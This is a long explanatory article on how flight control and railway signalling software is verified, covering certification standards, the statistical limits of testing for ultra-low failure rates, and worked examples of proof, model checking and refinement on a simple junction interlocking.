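# Formal verification of aircraft flight control and railway signalling: how the software is proved, how failures are attributed, and what can be claimed for AI

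## The systems, the standards and the basic terms

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive computer analysis, that a program or a model of it satisfies a stated property. Unlike a test, which tries one case at a time, a proof covers every case the model allows. Engineers apply the technique to some of the software that flies airliners and keeps trains apart, where one wrong output can kill many people. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in safety-critical software to the early 1990s, with train protection for the Paris and Calcutta subways among the early industrial cases.

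Both industries also investigate their accidents closely. Their public reports show which failures came from sensors, code or incorrect specifications. Anyone who wants to claim a reliability figure for conventional software or an AI-controlled system can start from these reports.

### The flight control chain

In older airliners, mechanical linkages carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire replaces these linkages with computers and electrical signals. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how this works. The pilot moves a sidestick, a small hand controller. Flight control computers treat the movement as a request for a change of path, work out which surfaces must move and how far, and send orders to the actuators, the hydraulic or electric devices that move the surfaces. Sensors measure the aircraft's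 response, and the computers use the measurements to correct their orders. The sensors include accelerometers, gyros that measure rates of rotation, and air data and inertial reference units, which supply quantities such as airspeed and attitude.

Control laws are the rules that turn stick position and sensor readings into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. On an Airbus, the laws in use depend on how many of the three reference units are working. With all three, the stick commands a load factor (the force that passengers feel as g), and the laws add protections, such as one that prevents stalling. With only one, warnings replace the protections. With none, the computers switch to a direct law, which works much like the controls of a conventional aircraft.

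Most links in the chain exist in several copies. According to *A fly by wire future*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a fly-by-wire aircraft has at least two air data probes, two attitude sensors, two flight computers and two actuators for each set of surfaces. Airbus aircraft have five to seven flight control computers and two more for the autopilot. Each flight control computer is in effect two machines running different software. One, the command channel, calculates the order for the actuators, and the other, the monitoring channel, checks it. If their results differ significantly, relays disconnect the computer from the actuators and a standby takes over almost at once. On the A340-600, four computers can control pitch, and any one of them is enough. Three would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added the fourth so that airlines could take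 off with one out of order.

### Interlocking and train protection

A train cannot swerve, and at speed it usually cannot stop within the distance its driver can see. Signalling therefore has to keep trains apart by reserving track for them in advance.

Interlocking is the function that lets a train proceed only after the system has set and locked a conflict-free route. Before a signal clears, the interlocking checks that the track ahead is empty and that the points (the movable rails at a junction) lie the right way. It locks the points so that they cannot move beneath the train, and it blocks every route that would cross or join this one. This prevents collisions at junctions and derailments on moving points, but it does not stop a driver from passing a red signal.

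Automatic train protection covers that gap. Equipment on the train receives the point up to which the train may travel and the speeds permitted on the way, continuously compares them with the train's position and speed, and applies the brakes before the train exceeds either limit. This prevents overruns and derailments from excessive speed. But the equipment does not check that the reserved route is safe. If the interlocking wrongly clears a route into occupied track, the train can collide even though the protection system is working correctly. Interlocking has also drawn the most research. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a survey of 328 papers on formal methods in railways, about two fifths of which concern interlocking.

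### Why a train can stop and an aircraft cannot

A stationary train is usually safe, so signalling engineers design equipment to turn signals red and apply the brakes when it detects a fault in itself. Normally the only harm is delay. But stopping can be dangerous if a train is on fire in a tunnel, and a long stoppage forces staff to move trains under manual procedures with fewer safeguards. A failure that leaves the railway less safe, such as a signal showing clear when the track ahead is occupied, is called a wrong-side failure. A signal stuck at red is a right-side failure.

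An aircraft in flight cannot be made safe by stopping it, as a train can at a red signal. The history by Traverse and colleagues shows that this began to matter for software with the Airbus A320. On the earlier A310, in the early 1980s, digital computers moved only the slats, flaps and spoilers. If one of these surfaces moved uncommanded, it could destroy the aircraft, but the crew could manage without the function, so a computer could switch itself off if it might be faulty. On the A320, which entered service in 1988, computers controlled all the surfaces, and Airbus had to design the system to be available in all circumstances. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, likewise requires the aircraft to remain controllable down to a landing or a ditching even if every engine fails.

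In a flight control system, every extra check that can shut a computer down makes a wrong output less likely but a lost output more likely. Standby computers ease this trade-off because one can shut down while another carries on. That may be why Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considers malfunction and unintended function often more serious than loss of function, even in aviation. Losing the output of all the computers, however, is as dangerous as a wrong command.

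### Faults, failures and errors

The later arguments depend on what "fault" and "failure" mean. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the European railway software standard usually known as EN 50716, distinguishes a fault, which is a state, from a failure, which is an event. Suppose a train protection program holds a limit of 90 km/h for a curve that trains can take safely only at 80. The wrong limit is a fault, and it may remain in the program for years. A failure occurs when a train approaches at 88 km/h and the program does not apply the brakes. In aviation, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on system safety, explicitly uses "failure" to cover both loss of function and malfunction.

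A random failure has a physical cause, such as wear or radiation, and occurs at a rate that engineers can measure. For example, a solder joint in a speed sensor may crack after years of vibration. Nobody can predict which sensor will fail next, but data from a large fleet give a good estimate of how many will fail each year. A systematic failure comes from a design fault and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. For example, if trains have the wrong speed limit for a curve, they will all fail to brake there every time.

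Software has no physical parts to wear out or break, so CENELEC classes every software fault as systematic. Hardware can have both random and systematic faults. Traverse and colleagues report an A320 flight on which the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and the aircraft lost both of its elevator and aileron computers. A batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specified one. The fault was systematic because nothing had worn out and the same heat would have disabled any computer with that component. It was also a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several redundant channels at once. The case persuaded Airbus that it was right to carry a second type of computer with different hardware and software.

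The wrong speed limit could have got into the program in two ways. If the specification gave 80 and a programmer typed 90, the program departs from its specification, which is an implementation error. If the specification itself gave 90 and the programmer copied it correctly, that is a requirement error. The program then matches its specification, but the train still derails. Comparing the program with its specification, by proof or by any other means, can expose only the implementation error. Rushby makes the same distinction using fuel management. Software may pump fuel between tanks exactly as its requirements specify, but the requirements may be wrong about what the aircraft needs for balance, tolerable loads on the structure and a steady supply to the engines. He attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements.

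In the FAA's guidance, "error" also covers mistakes by pilots and mechanics, and an error may cause a failure but does not itself count as one.

### One in a billion flight hours

In the FAA's text, the central rule for large aircraft requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more failures or errors, and a catastrophic one means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. The accompanying guidance translates this into an average probability per flight hour on the order of 10^-9 (one in a billion) or less.

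Rushby derives the figure of 10^-9 per hour as follows. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10^7 hours. Each aircraft is assumed to have 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, or 100 conditions. If none of these is to be expected even once in 10^7 hours, each must have a probability of about 1 in 100 × 10^7, or 10^-9 per hour. The figure can also be derived from accident history. Before software became widespread, serious accidents occurred about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused a tenth of them. That gives 10^-7 per hour for all systems together, and 10^-9 for each of 100 conditions.

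The inputs are round numbers, and they are out of date. Rushby points out that recent aircraft types have fleets of thousands, and that each aircraft flies more hours a year over a longer life, though their safety record is also better. The FAA treats the figure as an aid to engineering judgement and generally does not accept a calculation alone as sufficient. It also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and to show that the aircraft survives. *The Concept of an Autonomic Avionics Platform* (Annighoefer, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021) puts realistic hardware failure rates at about 10^-5 per hour, ten thousand times too high to meet the target, which is why aircraft carry multiple computers.

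The FAA takes a different approach to software, acknowledging in its guidance that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. It lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which is planned and documented work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. This work must be more rigorous when the possible outcome is worse. The usual guideline for software is DO-178C, which has assurance levels from A, the most demanding, to E. The table lists the failure condition for each level. Its counts of objectives come from Rushby and refer to DO-178B, the previous edition.

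| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour, on the order of | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 or less | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 10^-7 or less | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10^-5 or less | C | 57 |
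| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10^-3 or less | D | 28 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

Levels A and B differ by a single objective, but the tolerated failure rates associated with them differ by a factor of a hundred. Rushby calls this a conundrum. The objectives concern the correctness of the software and the thoroughness of the checking, and it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate. Authorities certify the complete aircraft or engine, not the software by itself.

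### The railway levels

European railways used EN 50128 for signalling software until CENELEC replaced it with EN 50716 in 2023. CENELEC gave national bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Software developed under the old standard may still count as compliant, so both numbers remain in use. Software is assigned a safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, or a lower grade called Basic Integrity. The greater the risk from software failure, the higher the level, which is determined by a hazard analysis of the whole system under a companion standard, EN 50126.

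The level then determines how the developer must work and who may check the work. Tables in CENELEC's standard rate each technique on a scale from mandatory to "not recommended". SIL 1 and 2 share one list of techniques, and SIL 3 and 4 share another. Artificial intelligence and machine learning are rated "not recommended" for software architecture at SIL 1 to 4. At SIL 3 and 4, the validator, who must agree before the software is released, may not report to the project manager.

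Neither sector proves all its software. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers the use of formal methods, but no rule makes them compulsory. Traverse and colleagues wrote in 2006 that Airbus carried out some formal proofs of its functional specifications "but still on a very limited basis". On the railway, the CENELEC standard highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and 4, but a developer can reach even SIL 4 with static analysis (automatic inspection or human review of the code without running it) and testing instead. According to the standard's introduction, nobody yet knows how to prove that a safety-related program of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. Read strictly, this rules out proving that a program has no faults at all, but not proving that it matches its specification, which railway engineers had been doing for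 about thirty years when the standard appeared.

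## Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Formal proof is appealing partly because of the limits of testing. The target for a catastrophic failure condition is 10^-9 per flight hour. If a software failure can cause the catastrophe by itself, the software must also fail less than once in a billion hours. If the software fails at a steady rate, a long run without failures is evidence that the rate is low, but showing that it is as low as 10^-9 per hour takes billions of hours, which nobody can complete before an aircraft enters service. Unless evidence that is quicker to gather can establish the rate, confidence in the software has to come from something other than watching it run. Proof is the obvious candidate because it also covers inputs that turn up only once in a billion hours.

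The FAA avoids the argument by accepting development assurance for software in place of a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think it unreasonable to exempt software when regulators treat the other risks numerically. They also defend the target of 10^-9 failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

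### How long the test has to run

Suppose a program's failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is then e^(-rt). A program that meets the 10^-9 target will pass a 1,000-hour test 99.9999% of the time. A program that fails a thousand times as often will still pass it 99.9% of the time, so a pass does almost nothing to distinguish the two.

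To claim with confidence c that the rate is below r, a tester needs a test that a program with rate r or worse would pass with a probability of at most 1 - c. Setting e^(-rt) equal to 1 - c and solving for t gives the required failure-free time:

t = -ln(1 - c) / r

Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than 10^-9 times per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, because -ln(0.05) is about 3.0. For 99% confidence it takes about 4.6 billion, because -ln(0.01) is about 4.6. With 100 computers running day and night, that is about 3,400 years and 5,300 years. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 billion hours for 95% confidence. If programmers repair the fault, the count of hours restarts at zero, because the repaired program is a different one. Some railway targets are stricter. Littlewood and Strigini mention a processor for urban trains that must fail less than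 10^-12 times per hour. Showing that with 95% confidence would take the same 100 computers over 3 million years.

Part 7, Annex D of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar table for developers who want to rely on the operating record of existing software. The values below are calculated from the formula using the strict end of each level's range, as in Annex D.

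| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Years with 100 computers, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3.0 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 3,400 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3.0 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 340 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 34 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 | 3.4 |

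*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints Annex D with a figure of 4.6 × 10^5 hours for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. This must be a misprint, since it is less than the 95% figure beside it. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives values ten times lower at every level because it uses the lenient end of each range. Even then, SIL 4 requires 300 million hours.

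In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion from a slightly different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, or 10^-10 per hour, and calculated the average wait to see one failure in testing. The wait is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, 11,415 years with 100 copies, and 114 years with 10,000. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

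Littlewood and Strigini use the Bayesian approach to work out what an observer should expect after a test without failures. The observer starts with beliefs about the unknown failure rate and updates them on the evidence. If the observer starts with almost no knowledge and sees t0 failure-free hours, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t0/(t0 + t). So 1,000 failure-free hours give only an even chance of another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of another billion. This is consistent with the earlier formula. With the same starting beliefs, 3 billion failure-free hours make the observer 95% sure that the rate is below 10^-9, but the chance of another 3 billion is still only even.

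An observer with good reason to expect a low failure rate can conclude more, but the confidence then comes mainly from that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is to show a median time to failure of a million hours with a 1,000-hour test. The observer essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Programmers normally repair faults as testing reveals them, and a reliability growth model uses the times between failures to predict how often the repaired program will fail. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend to the rate their target requires, about 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. To reach that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone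 would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if we generously assume that the trend continues that far.

Testing yields diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total running time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

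Running tests faster than real time saves much time only when the system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, and one that receives an input every hour needs 32 years. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, and at that rate testing still takes 1.14 million years.

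This part of the argument has weakened because computers have become far cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that very extensive testing on emulators is now feasible. Ten thousand emulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. The doubt is then about the test harness, which feeds in the inputs, and the oracle, which judges whether each output is correct. To support a claim of 10^-9, the simulation has to include conditions that arise once in hundreds of millions of hours, and at the right frequency. Engineers would need flight records of about that length to know the frequency.

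Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program, then take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If each of three versions fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about 3 executions in a trillion. This gain depends on independence, but in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, coincident failures were far more common than independence predicts. No feasible test can confirm independence. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, coincident failures would occur at a rate of around 10^-10 per hour. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, at 10^-7 per hour, 100 years of testing would still most likely reveal none. The different programs in the two channels of an Airbus computer may well make it safer, but no test of this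 kind can show that the pair achieves a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

A good record with earlier products does not help much either. If all n systems produced by a development method met their targets, and we know nothing else about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will also meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target.

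### Whether software has a failure rate at all

All these calculations treat software failures as random events. Some engineers reject this because software failures are systematic, and conclude that a program is either correct or incorrect and has no failure rate.

Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the failures are systematic, but point out that the inputs arrive at random. A program fails as often as it receives inputs that it handles wrongly. The train protection program with the wrong limit for a curve fails only when a train approaches at between 80 and 90 km/h. If one train in 10,000 does so, the program fails on one approach in 10,000, though nothing in the program is random. If the railway introduces faster trains, the failure rate may rise without any change to the software. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, the mix of conditions in which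 it is used.

Much of the disagreement on this point is about words. Nick Tudor, one of the critics, agreed in a mailing-list exchange that the environment is almost certainly random, and objected only to saying that the software has a "reliability". Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to refer instead to the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair". Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, still had to explain that a deterministic process need not be predictable.

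The conditions for using the formula are a more serious problem. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the program must start each run from a known state, its chance of failure must stay constant, someone must notice every failure, and future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. They describe a developer who has logged 100 million failure-free hours from an operating system and wants to claim SIL 3. Each run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its whole sequence of inputs counts as a single input. Hardly any such sequence occurs twice, and they see no practical way to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

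Daniels and Tudor argue that the conditions rarely hold. In their first example, a program's 16-bit counter returns to zero after 65,535, causing a wrong output, so the program works 65,535 times in a row and then fails. In another, a program cannot handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Defects also cluster. In one numerical library, about 80% of the components had none, so a component with one known defect is more likely to have others.

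Two replies followed in the same journal. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) agrees that the runs with the counter do not form a Bernoulli process, which is a series of separate trials with the same chance of failure in each, like repeated tosses of one coin. Each run changes the next, so an engineer who wants to use the statistics must reset the program before each trial. In the leap-day program, the date is an input, and a record of past dates is no evidence about future ones. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the leap-day case a textbook mistake in sampling and see it as no reason to give up statistics.

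The replies are right in principle about the leap day, but the mistake is easy to make. Software can depend on an input that its makers do not know about. Ladkin recounts a trial in the North Sea in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals and a ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use the signals, but one small component did.

Clustering of faults undermines the formula less than Daniels and Tudor suggest. Ladkin does not see how clustering is relevant, and he seems to be right for a test without failures. The formula concerns how often the program fails, and ten faults in one component cause no more failures than ten spread across the program if conditions trigger them equally often. Clustering matters more after a failure, when someone has to predict how the repaired program will behave.

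Daniels and Tudor make the stronger argument about duration. They argue that a million copies running for an hour each do not give the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin considers the two equivalent, which is true if every trial begins from the same state. But if the 16-bit counter goes up once a second, it returns to zero after about 18 hours, so a single copy left running will fail within a day even though a million copies would all pass a one-hour test. The test fleet of 100 computers therefore has to run for as long between restarts as the computers in service do.

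Recent theory also gives the critics some support. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the most pessimistic prediction that fits an assessor's stated beliefs and the test results. Salako and Muhammad assume that trials are independent and have a constant chance of failure, but they cite earlier work showing that small departures from these assumptions can change the results significantly.

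Even if these objections are right, testing still cannot demonstrate a rate of 10^-9. Where the conditions fail, a given number of failure-free hours usually supports a weaker claim than the formula suggests. Both sides agree that nobody can demonstrate such a rate before the software enters service. They disagree about whether statistics is useful for software with easier targets, and about what should replace it for the hardest targets.

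The standards differ too. The committee behind DO-178C warned that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate. It offered no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because it had no confidence in their results. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating a SIL 4 system.

The case for statistical testing is good when the target is easier. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the main software-based protection system was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because other protection, including a hard-wired system, backed it up. The formula, with demands in place of hours, requires about 4,600 demands without failure to show this with 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the target with high confidence. Demands on a reactor protection system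 are rare, perhaps a year apart, so they can reasonably be treated as independent. Even Daniels and Tudor allow that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Refusing all statistical evidence also has a drawback. Ladkin describes a company whose industrial sensors have had no software failures in decades. Its engineers wrote the software before the current edition of IEC 61508, so the rules nominally require them to rewrite it for a new safety-critical use. This would replace a program that has a long, good record with one that has hardly any record.

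For aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would rely on DO-178C, using formal methods wherever practical, supported by testing or simulation. (Tudor's company develops a formal verification tool.) They point out that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or C failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it rigorous, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the systems achieved 10^-9 and that they did so because they followed the standard.

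The formula gives an idea of how low a failure rate a service record can support. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014), a proposal for combining assurance with operating experience, puts the A320 series at over 62 million flights. If none of those flights had suffered a catastrophic software failure, the rate would be below about 5 × 10^-8 per flight at 95% confidence. Accumulating those flights took 26 years, and the calculation treats every version of the software as the same program.

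The limits of testing do not show that proof can do better. Butler and Finelli note that experiments can compare formal verification with using multiple versions of the software only for systems of low or moderate reliability. For the most critical systems, the choice between the two has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that one could in principle assign each proof a probability of being wrong, but that this probability would be hard to estimate. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting the obvious evidence of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false.

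## What a formal proof establishes and what it assumes

A proof can mislead if its model leaves something out or if engineers prove the wrong property. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the aviation guidance that became DO-333. That guidance accepts only sound methods, which never report a property as true when it may be false. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer.

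Brown and colleagues sort the methods into deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. Railway engineers also use refinement, in which they turn an abstract model into a program step by step and prove each step correct.

### A junction with two routes

In a simple example, two single tracks, A and B, merge at one set of points. The points must lie left for trains from A and right for trains from B. Each track has a signal, and a detector reports whether a train is in the section that contains the points. The interlocking program keeps five variables: the points (left or right), the lock (on or off), signal A and signal B (each red or green), and the section (clear or occupied). At the start, the points lie left, the lock is off, both signals are red and the section is clear. After that, only five rules can change the variables. Each rule has a guard, a condition that must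 be true before the rule can run.

| Rule | Guard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move points | Lock off | Points change to the other position |
| Clear A | Points left, lock off, section clear | Lock on, signal A green |
| Clear B | Points right, lock off, section clear | Lock on, signal B green |
| Train enters | Signal A or signal B green | Section occupied, both signals red |
| Train leaves | Section occupied | Section clear, lock off |

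The safety invariant is a statement that must be true in every state the program can reach:

- Signals A and B are never both green.
- If signal A is green, the points are locked left.
- If signal B is green, the points are locked right.

The ban on two green signals follows from the other two lines, because the points cannot lie left and right at once. Here a single variable holds their position, which rules that out automatically. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, works through a similar layout in which separate inputs report "left" and "right", and so has to add an axiom that the two are never both true.

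### Proving a rule against its contract

In deductive proof, an engineer gives each function a contract, made up of a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must be true when it ends. The idea goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced the notation P{Q}R. It means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q finishes.

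Hoare's axiom for assignment lets us work backwards from the postcondition. A statement about x is true after "x := f" if the same statement, with f in place of x, is true beforehand. For example, x + 1 must be below 10 before "x := x + 1" runs for x to be below 10 afterwards.

For "Clear A", the precondition is the invariant together with the guard, and the postcondition is the invariant. The function makes two assignments: it turns the lock on, then turns signal A green. We write "on" for the lock and "green" for signal A in the postcondition, and see what is left to prove:

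- The line about signal A becomes "the points lie left". The guard requires this.
- The line about signal B becomes "if signal B is green, the points lie right". They lie left, so signal B must be red. It is, because the guard requires the lock to be off, and the invariant allows a green signal B only with the lock on.

"Clear A" therefore preserves the invariant, whatever happened earlier. Each of these statements is a proof obligation. If the invariant is true at the start and every rule preserves it, it is true in every state the program can reach.

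But the "Train leaves" rule does not preserve it. If the section is occupied, signal A is green and the points are locked left, the invariant holds, but the rule would turn the lock off while signal A was still green. The program can never reach that state, because both signals turn red when a train enters, but the invariant does not rule it out. We have to add a fourth line: if the section is occupied, both signals are red. All five rules preserve the longer invariant.

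Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024), in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof, to prove that two incompatible routes in a simplified station are never active together. The proof succeeded only after they added the statement that no route is active while one of its tracks is free. A model checker found this statement in less than a second. The result applies to any station made of the same components, however many routes it has.

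Hoare's rules guarantee a program's result only if the program finishes. Suppose the junction's computer hangs just after it clears signal A. The signal stays green behind the first train, and a second train can follow it into the occupied section, even though every rule has a valid proof. Engineers need a separate argument that each function finishes in time.

### Searching every state

A model checker requires less input from the engineer. It begins with the starting state, applies every rule whose guard is true, and does the same with each new state until no new states appear. The junction's five two-valued variables have 32 possible combinations, but the program can reach only six. The checker confirms that the invariant holds in all six, without the fourth line.

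Now delete the guard on "Move points", so that the points can move with the lock on. The checker returns a counterexample, the shortest sequence of steps that breaks the invariant:

| Step | Rule applied | Points | Lock | Signal A | Signal B | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | Left | Off | Red | Red | Clear |
| 1 | Clear A | Left | On | Green | Red | Clear |
| 2 | Move points | Right | On | Green | Red | Clear |

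A train with a green signal on track A now meets points set for track B, and may derail.

Real counterexamples are much harder to read because, as Eriksson notes, they typically contain thousands or even millions of true-or-false variables. In his example, he deleted a check that one track was free, and the solver returned a case with a green signal and a train on that track. His algorithm traced the violation to the one input that the program no longer checked. It also listed the green signal as a cause, which is correct in a way, since keeping the signal red permanently would restore safety. An interlocking that never clears a signal would also satisfy our invariant, so a proof of safety is not evidence that trains can run.

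The number of combinations doubles with each two-valued variable. With 300 such variables there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, far too many to check one by one. Ter Beek and colleagues describe several ways round this. Engineers can leave out details that do not affect the property, or divide the network into parts. They can also use k-induction, in which they assume that the property held in the last k states and prove that it holds in the next. On the junction, k = 2 is enough without the fourth line, because no rule leads from a state that satisfies the invariant to one with a green signal and an occupied section.

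### Excluding overflow with intervals

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with a range, or some other set, that is sure to contain them. Suppose the junction's program also lets a signaller cancel a route, provided the approaching train can still stop before the signal. It calculates the stopping distance in metres from the train's speed, assuming braking at 1 m/s² and a margin of 200 metres. Each result goes into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values from -32,768 to 32,767. An analyser works out the ranges line by line:

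| Program line | Range |
|---|---|
| v := speed from the sensor, in m/s | 0 to 60 |
| s := v × v | 0 to 3,600 |
| b := s / 2 | 0 to 1,800 |
| d := b + 200 | 200 to 2,000 |

Every range fits, so no speed from 0 to 60 can cause an overflow.

The limit of 60 is an assumption about the sensor. If the sensor can send any value up to 255, v × v can reach 65,025, and the analyser raises an alarm. The effect of an overflow depends on the computer. Hoare lists three possibilities: the program never completes the operation, the result stays at the largest value available, or the result wraps round. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 200 m/s, so that v × v is 40,000. A computer that keeps the largest value calculates a stopping distance of 16,583 metres and does not cancel the route. A computer that wraps the result round calculates -12,568 metres and unlocks the points in front of a train that may be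 unable to stop.

Ranges can also be too wide. If v lies between 0 and 60, simple interval analysis puts v - v between -60 and 60, although the answer is always zero. The analyser may then raise a false alarm, warning of an error that cannot happen. Engineers at Airbus must still investigate every alarm from Astrée, an analyser for C programs, because a real error can hide others further on, as Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. If X lies between 0 and 10 and a program calculates 1/X on two successive lines, Astrée warns only about the first, because it treats the program as stopping there if X is zero.

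### From an abstract model to code

Refinement starts with a model so simple that its safety is obvious. For the junction, one variable is enough. It records the owner as route A, route B or nobody, so there can never be two owners. A route can become the owner only if nobody else is, and the owner can release the junction.

The five-variable program is a refinement of this model. Engineers connect the two with a gluing invariant, under which A owns the junction when the points are locked left, B owns it when they are locked right, and nobody owns it when the lock is off. They must then prove that each detailed rule has a guard at least as strict as that of the matching abstract rule, and that the two rules have matching effects, as *Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015) explains for Event-B. "Clear A" requires the lock to be off, so nobody owns the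 junction when the rule runs. It leaves the points locked left, which makes A the owner. "Move points" and "Train enters" do not change the owner, so they need no counterpart in the abstract model.

Stricter guards could eventually prevent every rule from running, so *Security Policy Enforcement Through Refinement Process* (2010) adds an obligation to prove that at least one rule can always run.

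In the B method, engineers keep refining the specification until it is in B0, a restricted form of the language that leaves no choices open. A translator then turns the B0 into ordinary code such as Ada. Event-B applies similar reasoning to whole systems, including equipment and operators. In both methods, the proof is only worth doing if the specification differs enough from the program. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, keep their specification abstract to avoid proving a program against a copy of itself.

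### What follows from the proof

Eriksson expresses the result as a theorem that P and D together imply R, where P is the model of the program, D is the description of the railway around it, and R is the requirement. A solver proves the theorem by showing that there is no case in which P and D are true and R is false.

The theorem applies to real trains only if the specification captures what safety requires, the environment behaves as modelled, the tools are sound and the hardware runs the program correctly. When all four conditions hold, the property holds in every execution and the trains are safe in the respects the property covers. Each condition needs evidence from outside the proof.

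The proof rules out a collision only if the program receives correct information about its environment. Suppose a train from A stops on the points and the detector wrongly reports the section as clear. The program applies "Train leaves" and unlocks the points, then moves them to the right and turns signal B green. Signal A is red and the points are locked right, as the invariant requires, but a second train runs into the first. The theorem is still true, because it is about the program's variable "section", which records only what the detector reports.

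The rules also assume that a train enters only on a green signal, so the model does not cover a driver who passes a red one. They treat the movement of the points as instantaneous, like any event in Event-B. Real points take several seconds to move, and if the program records them as "right" as soon as it sends the command, it can clear B while they are still halfway across. Eriksson's model includes this intermediate position.

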